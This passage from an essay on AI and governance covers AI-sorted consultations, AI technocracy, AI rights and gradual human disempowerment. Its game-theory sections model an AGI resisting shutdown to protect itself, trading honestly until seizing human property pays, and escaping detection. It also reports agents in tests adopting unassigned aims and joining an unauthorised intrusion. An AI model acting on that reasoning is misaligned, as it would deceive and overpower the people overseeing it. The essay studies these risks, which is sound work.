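Governments have since used AI on real consultations, mostly to sort answers. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 residents voted on about 4,000 ideas for the town's future in early 2025, and AI grouped the ideas by topic. More than 80 percent of voters agreed on over half of the ideas. This agreement is encouraging, but residents could support as many ideas as they liked, and a council cannot fund most of them. A British government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water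 industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work.

Other researchers have tried to replace the respondents. In late 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported interviewing 1,052 Americans for two hours each and giving the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted the participants' answers to a standard survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later. James Bisbee and colleagues found that answers from less detailed imitations varied too little between simulated people and changed with the wording of the instructions.

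A council could consult such imitations every day at little cost. But if the town has 10,000 motorists and the villages have 200 bus passengers, a random sample of 100 will include about two passengers, and an accurate summary would barely mention them. Real passengers can tell a councillor at a meeting that they will lose their jobs, and she might change her mind. An imitation can also describe such a loss, but it cannot vote against her if she ignores it.

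### Who should choose between buses and roads

Suppose the council has estimated the yearly benefits as follows.

| | People who benefit | Benefit to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 200 | $6,000 | $1.2 million |
| Roads | 10,000 | $180 | $1.8 million |

If a dollar counts the same whoever gets it, the council should repair the roads. If the villagers are poorer and the council gives each dollar of benefit to them more than 1.5 times the weight of a dollar of benefit to others, it should pay for the buses.

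In 2020 the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra published what he called a shallow defence of AI technocracy, or government by AI systems acting as experts. He argued that AI might find better policies for problems too complicated for people, and that the common objections are not decisive, partly because they also apply to government by human experts. The budget example gives his argument some support, because an AI system might discover that the repairs would actually save each motorist only $110, which would make the buses the better choice even if every dollar counts the same.

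It might also find an option nobody had considered. Suppose minibuses that run on request cost $400,000 and give the villagers $1 million in benefits, and the other $600,000 repairs the worst roads and gives motorists $1.5 million. This plan beats roads alone if a dollar to a villager counts for more than 30 cents to a motorist, and it beats buses alone if the villager's dollar counts for less than $7.50. Few people hold views outside that range, so the technical work of finding this plan has made the disagreement over values matter much less.

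The philosopher John Danaher had argued in 2016 that government by algorithm, which he called algocracy, could produce good results and still lose its legitimacy if the people it affected could neither follow its decisions nor take part in them. He doubted that human reviewers could keep up with increasingly complicated systems. In the example, villagers can check the benefit figures and dispute them at a meeting. They could not do this if a model had ranked ten thousand possible budgets using thousands of variables and given only a plausible explanation of its choice.

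Human councils can be opaque too, and the villagers may take part and still not get a bus. They would lose a simple vote by 10,000 to 200, but they can look for allies, offer their support on another issue and try again next year. Under an AI system with fixed priorities, they would first have to find someone who could change those priorities. Danaher's objection is therefore stronger against software that makes the final choice than against software that finds options for a council to debate.

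A third view is that no expert could make the choice correctly, because there is no fact about how much weight a villager's dollar should get. An AI system could estimate a weight from past budgets, but that would repeat the priorities of earlier councils. It could average residents' opinions, but then somebody has to decide whether the villagers' opinions about their own bus should count for more. United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* similarly argues that an AI designing rules for markets can search through millions of possible rules, but that aims such as efficiency and fairness often conflict.

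As a compromise, elected councillors could set the weight in public and let AI do the rest. This would be more open than most budgets are now, but Simon's work suggests it would not settle every choice in advance. He and two co-authors described how a US agency that created jobs in the 1930s had to choose between helping the unemployed at once and reviving the economy, and nobody had told its officials how much of one to give up for the other. The same problem would arise on a smaller scale with the town's software. If the minibus can reach only a dialysis patient or six commuters, the councillors' weight on a villager's dollar doesn't determine whom to pick up, because all seven are villagers.

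## AI systems that act outside human rules, and rules made for them

The town's software takes the villagers into account because councillors told it to and can replace it if it stops. An AGI that nobody could replace would need another reason to respect people's property and keep its agreements with them. Some writers think self-interest could be that reason, because AI systems would gain from trading with people and from laws that also protected AI systems from each other. A simple calculation suggests that this reason would weaken as the AGI became more powerful. AI systems might also manage without human institutions in their dealings with each other. The rules researchers have proposed for AI systems are still mostly untested.

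### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume discussed the sensible knave in a 1751 book, where he also imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were much weaker in body and mind. They could not resist or make people feel their resentment. Hume thought people should treat them gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. The creatures could not own anything, because they would keep their possessions only as long as people let them.

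This follows from Hume's account of property as mutual restraint, since the strong would gain nothing from the restraint of creatures too weak to rob them. With an AGI, people could be the weaker creatures. Hume added that Europeans' superiority over the peoples of America had tempted them to imagine they were the stronger creatures and to throw off all restraints of justice. His example suggests that the stronger side may stop following the rules well before the weaker side is helpless.

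Hume's case leaves out two things that might protect the weak. The strong might gain more by trading with them than by robbing them, and the strong might restrain each other.

### Law among unequal parties

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson described asking students what kind of robots they would like to have around. Most wanted weak, stupid and short-lived ones. Hanson compared this with choosing a country to move to. People would want a place where they could sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and not worry about theft. Few would look for a country with sickly and stupid inhabitants, or choose one by surveying its people's values.

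In Hanson's view, while robots are about as capable as people, the best robots are able partners who obey the law. When robots become far more capable, people will be like retirees in a foreign country, with little to sell but with savings to live on, and will depend on the robots to respect their property. He thought people could prosper for a long time if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people's property.

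One reader replied that engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law could give them other good values too. This objection is fair if robots have to be trained to obey the law, but weaker if they obey because each needs the law's protection from the others.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how that protection might extend to people. Suppose nobody has more power than everyone else combined. Without law, the strongest coalition can rob the rest, but constant fighting makes the whole group poorer. Law is a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked. Robbers have to recruit a majority in secret to overturn it, and anyone they approach may report them.

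They also have to consider what happens after a successful robbery. Suppose 100 owners have equal power and one unit of property each. Sixty of them rob the other 40, and the fighting destroys half of what they take. Each robber then has 1.33 units. But now everyone knows that a majority can get away with robbery, and 36 of the 60 might rob the other 24. If each robber is equally likely to be a victim, they will have 1.07 units on average after the second robbery and 0.85 after a third in the same proportions, which is less than they started with. So they have good reason to leave the first 40 alone.

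This reasoning fails if one AI system is stronger than everyone else combined, because that system needs no allies. It also fails if the 40 are humans and the 60 are AI systems, because everyone can then see an obvious place for the robbery to stop, and each robber can expect to keep the 1.33. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* advises against separate laws for people and AI systems because they would mark the boundary between the two groups. It is hard to tell how much the law protects weak people today, since most people would not want to rob the elderly even if they could.

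### Contracts and property for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a case with that dividing line. It has one human player and one AI player, an AGI that is about as capable as people but has different goals from its owner. The law now treats AI systems as property. An owner who discovers the difference in goals will want to switch the AGI off or retrain it, which gives the AGI a reason to resist. Police and soldiers would side with the owner, so the AGI has a reason to disable them too. Each cell of the table lists the people's payoff, then the AGI's, and "attack" includes switching the AGI off.

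| | AGI attacks | AGI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AGI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the obvious remedies would not solve it. Threatening to punish the AGI would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off. People could promise never to do that, but they would gain by breaking the promise later. A peace treaty would not be enforceable either, since the winner of a war might leave no court to enforce it.

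One proposal would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AGI could then sell a vaccine design in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each deal is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 units to each side, more than either could get by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and are too optimistic in saying that including it would generally just mean more deals. If *w* is again the weight on the next deal, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *w*), which is 30 if *w* is 0.9 and exceeds 5,000 only if *w* is above 0.9994. Their argument could still hold, because people and AI systems might make millions of deals before either became impatient. But it then depends on how much trade is worth in a given time, which they do not estimate in the model.

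Even very valuable trade would not guarantee peace. Suppose each side gets 6,000 if both trade. If one side trades and the other attacks, the side that trades gets 0, when it would have got 1,000 by attacking too. In this example, trading is the better choice only if the other side is less than 50% likely to attack. Contract rights can turn the dilemma into a coordination game, but both sides attacking remains an equilibrium.

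Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because her half hour is worth $500. An AGI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, because people don't need chips to live. But if it is short of energy, which people also use, it might do better to take over the power supply and let them starve.

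Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, since any of these could quickly upset the balance of power. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving them inalienable ownership of the computing resources they need and of their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some experts worry that rights for AI would outlaw an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and that courts could settle conflicts between people and AI systems in the same way. This answer is reasonable when there is time for a hearing, but in an emergency people would have to switch the system off first and justify it afterwards.

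### When seizure would pay

Suppose lawful trade with people is worth 10 a period to an AGI, and *w* is 0.9. Trading forever is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Seizing people's property is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, because a failed attempt also ends the trade. If *p* is the chance of success, seizure is worth 500*p* on average, so the AGI does better to keep trading only if *p* is below 20 percent.

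Greater power would probably raise *p*. It might also make trade less valuable, as the AGI learned to make what it used to buy.

| Value of trade each period | Value of trading forever | Seizure pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 40% |
| 10 | 100 | 20% |
| 5 | 50 | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 2% |

A more patient AGI would not necessarily be safer. Raising *w* to 0.99 makes trade worth 1,000, but it also raises the value of property that yields 50 a period from 500 to 5,000, so the threshold stays at 20 percent. An AGI that expected its owner to replace it would be more dangerous, because a successful seizure would also remove that risk. If the risk cut *w* to 0.5 for trade alone, trade would be worth only 20 and the property would still be worth 500, so seizure would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 4 percent. This supports Salib and Goldstein's view that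 treating AI systems purely as property could make conflict more likely. The best hope in Hanson's argument is that other AI systems would keep *p* low by enforcing the law.

The AGI could also trade for a while and seize later. Suppose its chance of success is 10 percent now and will be 90 percent in ten periods. Seizing now is worth 50 and trading forever is worth 100, but trading for ten periods and then seizing is worth 222, about 65 from the trade and 157 from the seizure. Years of honest dealing would therefore be weak evidence that the AGI would remain honest.

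People who foresaw this would have reason to attack first, and so would other countries. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that a nuclear power could strike if it believed a rival would soon have an AGI able to take over the world, even if such an AGI is impossible.

Training might give an AGI a reason to obey the law even if it is powerful. In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued for law-following AI, agents designed to refuse to break certain important laws even when their users order them to. Suppose training makes the AGI count breaking the law as a loss of 300, whether or not the seizure succeeds. Seizure is then worth 500*p* − 300, and is the better choice only if *p* is above 80 percent. If the loss is 400 or more, seizure is never the better choice.

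Finding out whether the training has worked is difficult because, while *p* is below 20 percent, an AGI with no respect for the law would behave just like one with great respect for it.

Law-following AI would also restrain the people who use it, because it could refuse an unlawful order, like the officers in Basu's account of the state. It might still carry out a cruel order if the order was lawful.

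### Programs that read each other's code

AI systems that did not rely on human courts would still need some way to trust each other. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described one in 2004. Each player submits a program that chooses their move, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Suppose the orange buyer and seller both submit a program that acts honestly if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Both programs then act honestly, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program cheats, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium, even if the two never deal again and no court can punish them.

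This program is fragile, because it would cheat an honest partner whose code had an extra space. Caspar Oesterheld, another computer scientist, later proposed a program that simulates the other one and copies its move. To keep two of these from simulating each other forever, each is honest without running a simulation in a small share of cases. If that share is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both programs are honest. A program that always cheats gets a payoff of 5 in 5 percent of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.2 on average, which is less than the 3 it could get by being honest.

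Hume thought that reading each other's minds would not be enough for people to make promises, because they could change their minds afterwards. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem only if nobody can change them once they have read each other. Somebody also has to guarantee that the code on display is the code that is running. A language model's code is largely a list of billions of numbers, and there is no simple way to tell from them what the model will do.

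Even with perfect transparency, the programs would still need a focal point or a convention to decide how to share the gains, because many outcomes are possible, as with repeated dealing.

Foresight Institute suggests that people could make reliable agreements through transparent AI agents, whose code others can read. Alice's agent might release her half of a project as soon as Bob's half arrived, and Bob could check this in advance by reading the agent's code. But it also warns that AI agents might cooperate better with each other than with people, who cannot show anyone their code. This could make the law less able to protect the weak. A conspiracy against the law is risky because any recruit may report it, but agents that could read a recruit's code might be able to check beforehand whether it would.

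### Records instead of money

In 1998 the economist Narayana Kocherlakota published a proof that a complete memory of past dealings can do whatever money does as a means of payment. In Menger's puzzle, for example, the grower can give oranges to the weaver, the weaver can give cloth to the smith, and the smith can give a knife to the grower. Nobody gets anything back from the person they supplied. With money, a coin travels round the circle the other way, and whoever holds it can show that they have supplied something. If everyone could consult a complete and truthful record, they could see who had supplied something without the coin, and refuse to supply anyone who had taken goods and given nothing.

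A record can even do some things that money cannot. If a weaver loses her coins, she cannot buy oranges, but a record would still show that she supplied the cloth. People have never been able to record all their dealings, but AI agents might come much closer. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) cite Kocherlakota's result as a precedent for their view that the institutions a group can use depend on what its members can do.

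The result does not make prices unnecessary. If frost destroys half the oranges, a record of past dealings shows who has supplied cloth, but not how much cloth an orange is now worth. Agents would still need something like the price of tin in Hayek's example to know to use fewer oranges.

They would also have to prevent fraud. Hadfield and Koh discuss a 2025 model by the economist Harry Pei in which players can manipulate their records. In the model, cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived, but it can sometimes survive if their lifespans are moderate. Hadfield and Koh also point out that a permanent record could be too harsh, since it might exclude an agent forever for breaking one contract by accident.

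### Conventions among language models

Simple conventions seem to arise easily among AI agents. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported experiments with groups of 24 to 200 agents running on language models. In each round, two agents picked a name from the same list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a single name without any announcement or leader.

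Some names became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference between them at the start. A small group of agents that always used a different name could also get the others to switch, if the group was large enough. A company that ran many agents might therefore be able to choose a convention for everyone else's agents.

The experiment is good evidence that language models can solve coordination games by following precedent, as the telephone users of Oberlin did. It does not show that they would keep a norm that required sacrifice, because no agent could gain by using the wrong name. Agents may also coordinate against people's wishes. Törnberg describes how, in July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests developed shared conventions and adopted aims nobody had given them, and many joined an unauthorised intrusion into another company's systems.

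### Debts and punishments for agents that can be copied

Records and contracts rely on a debtor remaining one identifiable debtor, but an AI agent can be copied in a moment. Gurney and Morstatter describe three ways rules could treat a copy of an agent that plans delivery routes.

| The copy counts as | Who has to do the work | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | Whichever agent took the task | That agent |
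| Licensed capacity | A temporary worker with no account | The owner of the original skill |
| A successor | The original and all its successors, until one of them does it | The one that does it |

Suppose a customer has paid an agent in advance for 50 route plans, and the agent then copies itself. If the copy counts as a new supplier, it owes the customer nothing. The agent could send all its new business to the copy and leave the customer with a claim on an original that has no income. If the copy counts as a successor, it inherits the original's commitments but not its money, so the customer can demand the plans from either one. Treating the copy as a successor makes it harder for an agent to escape a promise by copying itself, although the copy may have to keep a promise it gained nothing from.

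Licensing creates no new participant that could take the business from its owner. But each temporary worker disappears after its task, so a customer who receives a bad plan needs another rule that makes the owner responsible.

Gurney and Morstatter simulated all three arrangements with 16 agents, 16 copies, 8 customers and 64 tasks. The agents planned the same routes at the same times in every case, and only the institutional facts differed. For example, 24 participants ended up with accounts under licensing, compared with 40 under each of the other arrangements. Every task succeeded, so they didn't test what would happen if a copy failed to do its work. The simulation shows that software can run these rules, but not that the rules would work well.

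Copying also makes punishment harder. Deleting one of 1,000 identical copies would hardly deter an AI system that cared only about its goal, because the other 999 could keep pursuing it. Deleting all of them might deter it, but would also destroy copies that had since developed differently and done nothing wrong. *Against Coercion* leaves the question of how to count copies to wider public discussion. Gurney and Morstatter mention a legal proposal to put many changing copies inside one stable legal entity, much as a company remains the same while its staff change.

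Deposits would be simpler in some cases. If an agent would lose its deposit by cheating, and the deposit is as large as the fine in the orange trade would have to be, the agent has no reason to cheat, however many names it uses. But where courts catch few cheats, the deposit would have to be large, and many honest newcomers may not be able to afford it.

Hadfield and Koh discuss two broader ways to assign legal responsibility for an agent's actions. A government could require every agent to have a registered person or company responsible for it, but the law seldom holds people liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent. Alternatively, a government could treat agents as legal persons, which would work only if they had property that a court could seize. Registration seems safer while agents have owners. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would require something closer to legal personhood,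 because an agent has nothing of its own to trade or lose if its owner can take all its earnings.

### Törnberg's principles

Ostrom drew her principles from villages and fisheries whose rules had lasted. Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions in which AI agents work together, and illustrates them with a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are agents:

1. Agents that benefit from shared work must contribute to it, for example by reviewing other papers before they submit their own.
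2. Those with authority must give reasons for their decisions, and others must be able to appeal.
3. Separate decisions need separate procedures, so that reviewers judge whether a result is sound without having to decide how important it is.
4. Agents should judge independently before they see each other's views, and should run on different models where possible.
5. Results must remain open to correction, with rewards for agents that find errors.
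6. People decide on the aims and the acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods.
7. People watch how the rules work in practice and revise them.

The fourth principle concerns the mistakes that agents share when they run on the same model, which is a much worse problem for AI than for villagers. If ten reviewers all run on the same model, their agreement could be worth little more than one opinion.

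Törnberg presents the principles as hypotheses, because nobody knows whether rules that work for people will work for agents. Researchers could test them by giving matched groups of agents the same task under different rules, which Ostrom could not do with villages. Törnberg runs an experimental journal, MoltJournal, that already applies five of the seven principles. He expects that some rules could backfire. For example, agents that have to write reviews might write worthless ones, or agree to praise each other's papers.

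Agents would have their own reasons to follow several of these rules, since a journal full of errors would be of little use to them. But the sixth rule leaves the choice of aims to people. Agents with other aims would follow it only while people could still enforce it, or if their training had made them respect it.

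## Human influence when institutions no longer need people

People could hold AI agents to Törnberg's sixth rule only while they still controlled the courts, tax offices and armies that enforce rules. Some researchers think people could lose that control gradually, without any AI system seizing it. Governments and firms have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and obedience, and AI could make all three less necessary. Governments that live on oil revenue are the closest historical comparison, and they give this argument some support, though the evidence comes mostly from dictatorships. Voters and owners might still keep control by law. In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued in public about how much control people should ever give up.

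### How institutions could drift away from people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states give people much of what they want, though never all. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy from a company, and partly because economies and states need them. A café sells decent coffee because its customers have wages to spend, and a government that let its workers starve would soon collect very little tax. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output, and payment for labour about 60 percent, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues think people easily overlook how much being needed matters, because nobody has seen a state or an economy that could do without people.

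If AI does most work better and more cheaply, people lose some of both kinds of influence. A strike achieves nothing when the employer can run the factory without the strikers. Managers may not want to hand decisions to AI, but a firm that has a person check every decision could lose its customers to a faster firm that doesn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them easier to replace. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

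People might hardly notice losing influence at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose people spend 100 a year and AI systems spend almost nothing for their own purposes. Later, people spend 200, but AI systems spend 1,800 on computing and energy for themselves. If prices stay the same, people can buy twice as much as before, but their share of all spending has fallen from nearly everything to a tenth. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people could not afford food or housing.

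The argument passes Elster's test for functional explanations better than most because it specifies a causal loop, in which people who are reasonably well treated supply the labour and taxes that keep the institution going. The strength of that loop compared with elections, law or ordinary decency is much harder to judge, and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the mechanisms in their scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

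### An army, a tax system and a court

Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 soldiers to clear a square of protesters, and one in five would refuse. Those 200 might persuade others to refuse too. If ten technicians could do the same job with armed machines, the ruler would only have to find ten willing people. The ruler could also treat the rest of the population worse, since there would be no need to keep the soldiers' families content. Better surveillance might let the ruler stop the protest before it began.

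Taxes give a government a reason to look after people, whatever its intentions. Suppose it raises 100 a year from taxes on wages and spends 15 of that on schools and clinics. If wages would fall by a quarter without those services, cutting them would save the government 15 but lose it 25 in tax.

| | Most revenue comes from wages | Most revenue comes from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 80 | 20 |
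| Tax on AI companies and other sources | 20 | 80 |
| Revenue lost by closing schools and clinics | 20 | 5 |
| Government's gain from closing them | −5 | +10 |

Even a government as selfish as Olson's settled bandit would keep the schools open under the conditions in the first column, but under those in the second it would close them unless voters stopped it or it had principles against doing so.

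AI might make courts better at most of their work but worse at protecting people against the government. That protection depends on officials who will carry out rulings the government dislikes. In 1832, Georgia's officials refused to carry out the Supreme Court ruling that should have freed Samuel Worcester. If machines had run the prison, his release would have depended on whether they followed orders from the court or the governor. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that laws drafted and interpreted by AI could become too complicated for people to follow. A tenant might then have to rely on AI both to find out whether she had any rights and to check the answer.

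### Why one institution may not rescue another

The government could tax AI companies and share out the money. This would keep people fed and make them safer from the market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also change who depends on whom. The government has a reason to listen to a worker who pays $10,000 a year in tax, because it wants the money. If that worker instead lived on a government payment of $30,000 a year, she would depend on the state, which could take the payment away and would have less reason to listen to her.

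Companies can also use their money to weaken the rules meant to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have reason to oppose some regulation, and governments have reason to avoid falling behind other countries. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to slow the process, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

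The argument about dependence on the state seems right about bargaining power, but it does not count against every way of sharing the money. If every adult owned AI company shares that the government could not easily confiscate, the government would have less to threaten people with, though they would still rely on courts to protect the shares.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

Kulveit and colleagues mostly fear that states will need people too little. Bullock and colleagues add the danger that at least some people could stop needing the state enough. They use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and the rest of society is strong enough to restrain it. On either side are a despotic Leviathan, a state that nobody can restrain, and an absent Leviathan, a state too weak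 to govern.

AGI could make a state too powerful or too weak. If the tax office can examine every payment, it can catch evasion but also watch the government's critics. If companies and wealthy people have better AI than the tax office, they may be able to hide so much income that the state can't pay for courts or police. The obvious way to help a weak tax office is to give it more powerful AI, but that can also make surveillance of critics easier. Bullock and colleagues therefore want any such increase in the state's abilities to come with human oversight and privacy technology.

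Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is more concerned with who owns the AI. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of rival countries exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics. They could then punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, as if most of its skilled workers had gone on strike at once. If AI makes central ownership more efficient, as argued earlier, such concentration becomes more likely. Competition between leading AI companies reduces the risk, and Carvalho regards competition policy as a critical remedy.

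Carvalho's other main worry, which competition would not remove, is that rich and powerful people would no longer depend on everyone else. They supported public education partly because they needed educated workers, and he thinks they would have no such reason to support a basic income. He compares the possible loss of status with that of Japan's samurai, whose skill with swords counted for little once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

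A small group might also take power suddenly. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove an old obstacle to coups, the need for many people to cooperate. They worried about AI systems being openly or secretly loyal to one leader, and about a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. Their proposed remedies include building AI to follow the law, having outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the same capabilities.

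### Governments that live on oil

Oil lets a government raise money without taxing people much or needing them to be productive. Political scientists call countries funded this way rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of what happens when a state depends less on its citizens. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and pay important supporters, such as army officers, to stay loyal.

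Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had found no general tendency for oil or minerals to prevent democracy. They followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, because they thought earlier studies might have confused cause and effect or missed some other feature of oil countries that kept them authoritarian.

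Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did so in 1949, so data from most of the two centuries could show little about oil's effect. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries producing at least $500 worth per person.

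Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and rulers began to receive the profits.

They also answer Haber and Menaldo's observation that most countries relying on oil or minerals eventually became more democratic. Suppose democracy scores rise by 2 points in oil countries and by 6 points in other countries. Oil may still have held the oil countries back, even though they became more democratic.

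Andersen and Ross have the better case for the period since 1980, which is the more relevant period. Their result is not conclusive, because many oil producers are in the Middle East, and the region may have missed the wave of new democracies around 1990 for reasons other than oil. Comparing each country with its own past accounts for lasting differences between countries, but not for a political wave that reached only some regions.

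The comparison with AI is also imperfect. The evidence mainly concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also fear for democracies. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Most countries would also resemble oil producers before nationalisation, because the profits from AI would go to foreign companies rather than their own governments. But oil never replaced soldiers, police or judges, so a government with both AI revenue and AI enforcement would need its people less than any oil state has.

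### Keeping control without being needed

People often control institutions that don't need their work. Someone who inherits shares in a company can help vote out its directors without ever having worked there. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend a great deal on their pensions and health care, partly because pensioners vote. If legal rights are enough to give pensioners influence, they might also be enough when institutions no longer need anyone's work.

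But other people enforce those rights. A government that cancelled an election would have to worry about civil servants, police and soldiers, many of whom have elderly parents and expect to be old themselves. Legal control could survive automation if courts and parliaments, as well as the government of the day, had authority over the machines that replaced these workers. This would be much easier to arrange while people were still needed, because they could refuse to cooperate with a bad arrangement. Ownership is a weaker protection than votes for most people, since they own few shares or none.

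The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving people plenty of time to adapt. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and retrained workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and people to spend a growing share of their work directing and checking AI. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to have large effects, but they also describe how old computer systems, untrained staff and public distrust delay its use.

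AI adoption has been very fast in some places. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). But a company that builds AI faces unusually few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so it is a poor guide to how soon a tax office or an army will adopt AI. Slow adoption would give people time to write protective rules, but they might not use that time, and a slow loss of influence is harder to notice than a sudden one.

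### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026 people in the AI industry were using the word "handover" for the idea that humanity should let AI direct its future. In an October lecture, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, said there was a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people shared this view because they thought the change was inevitable rather than good, and he urged the audience to reject it. OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as his own opinion.

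Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI could demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing would be irrational or even unethical. They compared this to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had previously said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

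Executives at Anthropic's rivals had spoken against handing human control over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not be okay with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He said the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products.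 Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

His distinction is clear at the extremes, since a car that chooses its own route is not governing anyone. It is less clear for institutions, because governing consists largely of tasks. If a council let AI draft its budget and kept the final vote, but no longer understood the budget well enough to change it, AI would in practice be governing the town, even though no one had decided that it should. One possibility Amodei described in a 2024 essay is an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. Running such an economy would also be much closer to governing than to driving a car.

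Some people defend handing control to AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want a handover but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo also discusses the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned with them. She objects that she cannot see how people could establish that alignment, what democracy would mean afterwards, or when most of humanity would have consented. The objection about consent would remain even if the AI governed very well.

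On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an alternative in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which is to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that most AI companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan, and that the only workable alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. OpenAI's limit would at least address the source of the problem, because people would remain useful if AI were not too far ahead of them. But if only one company kept to the limit, it could lose its customers to a competitor that did not. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to push people out of firms.

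### Burnham's call for lasting human control

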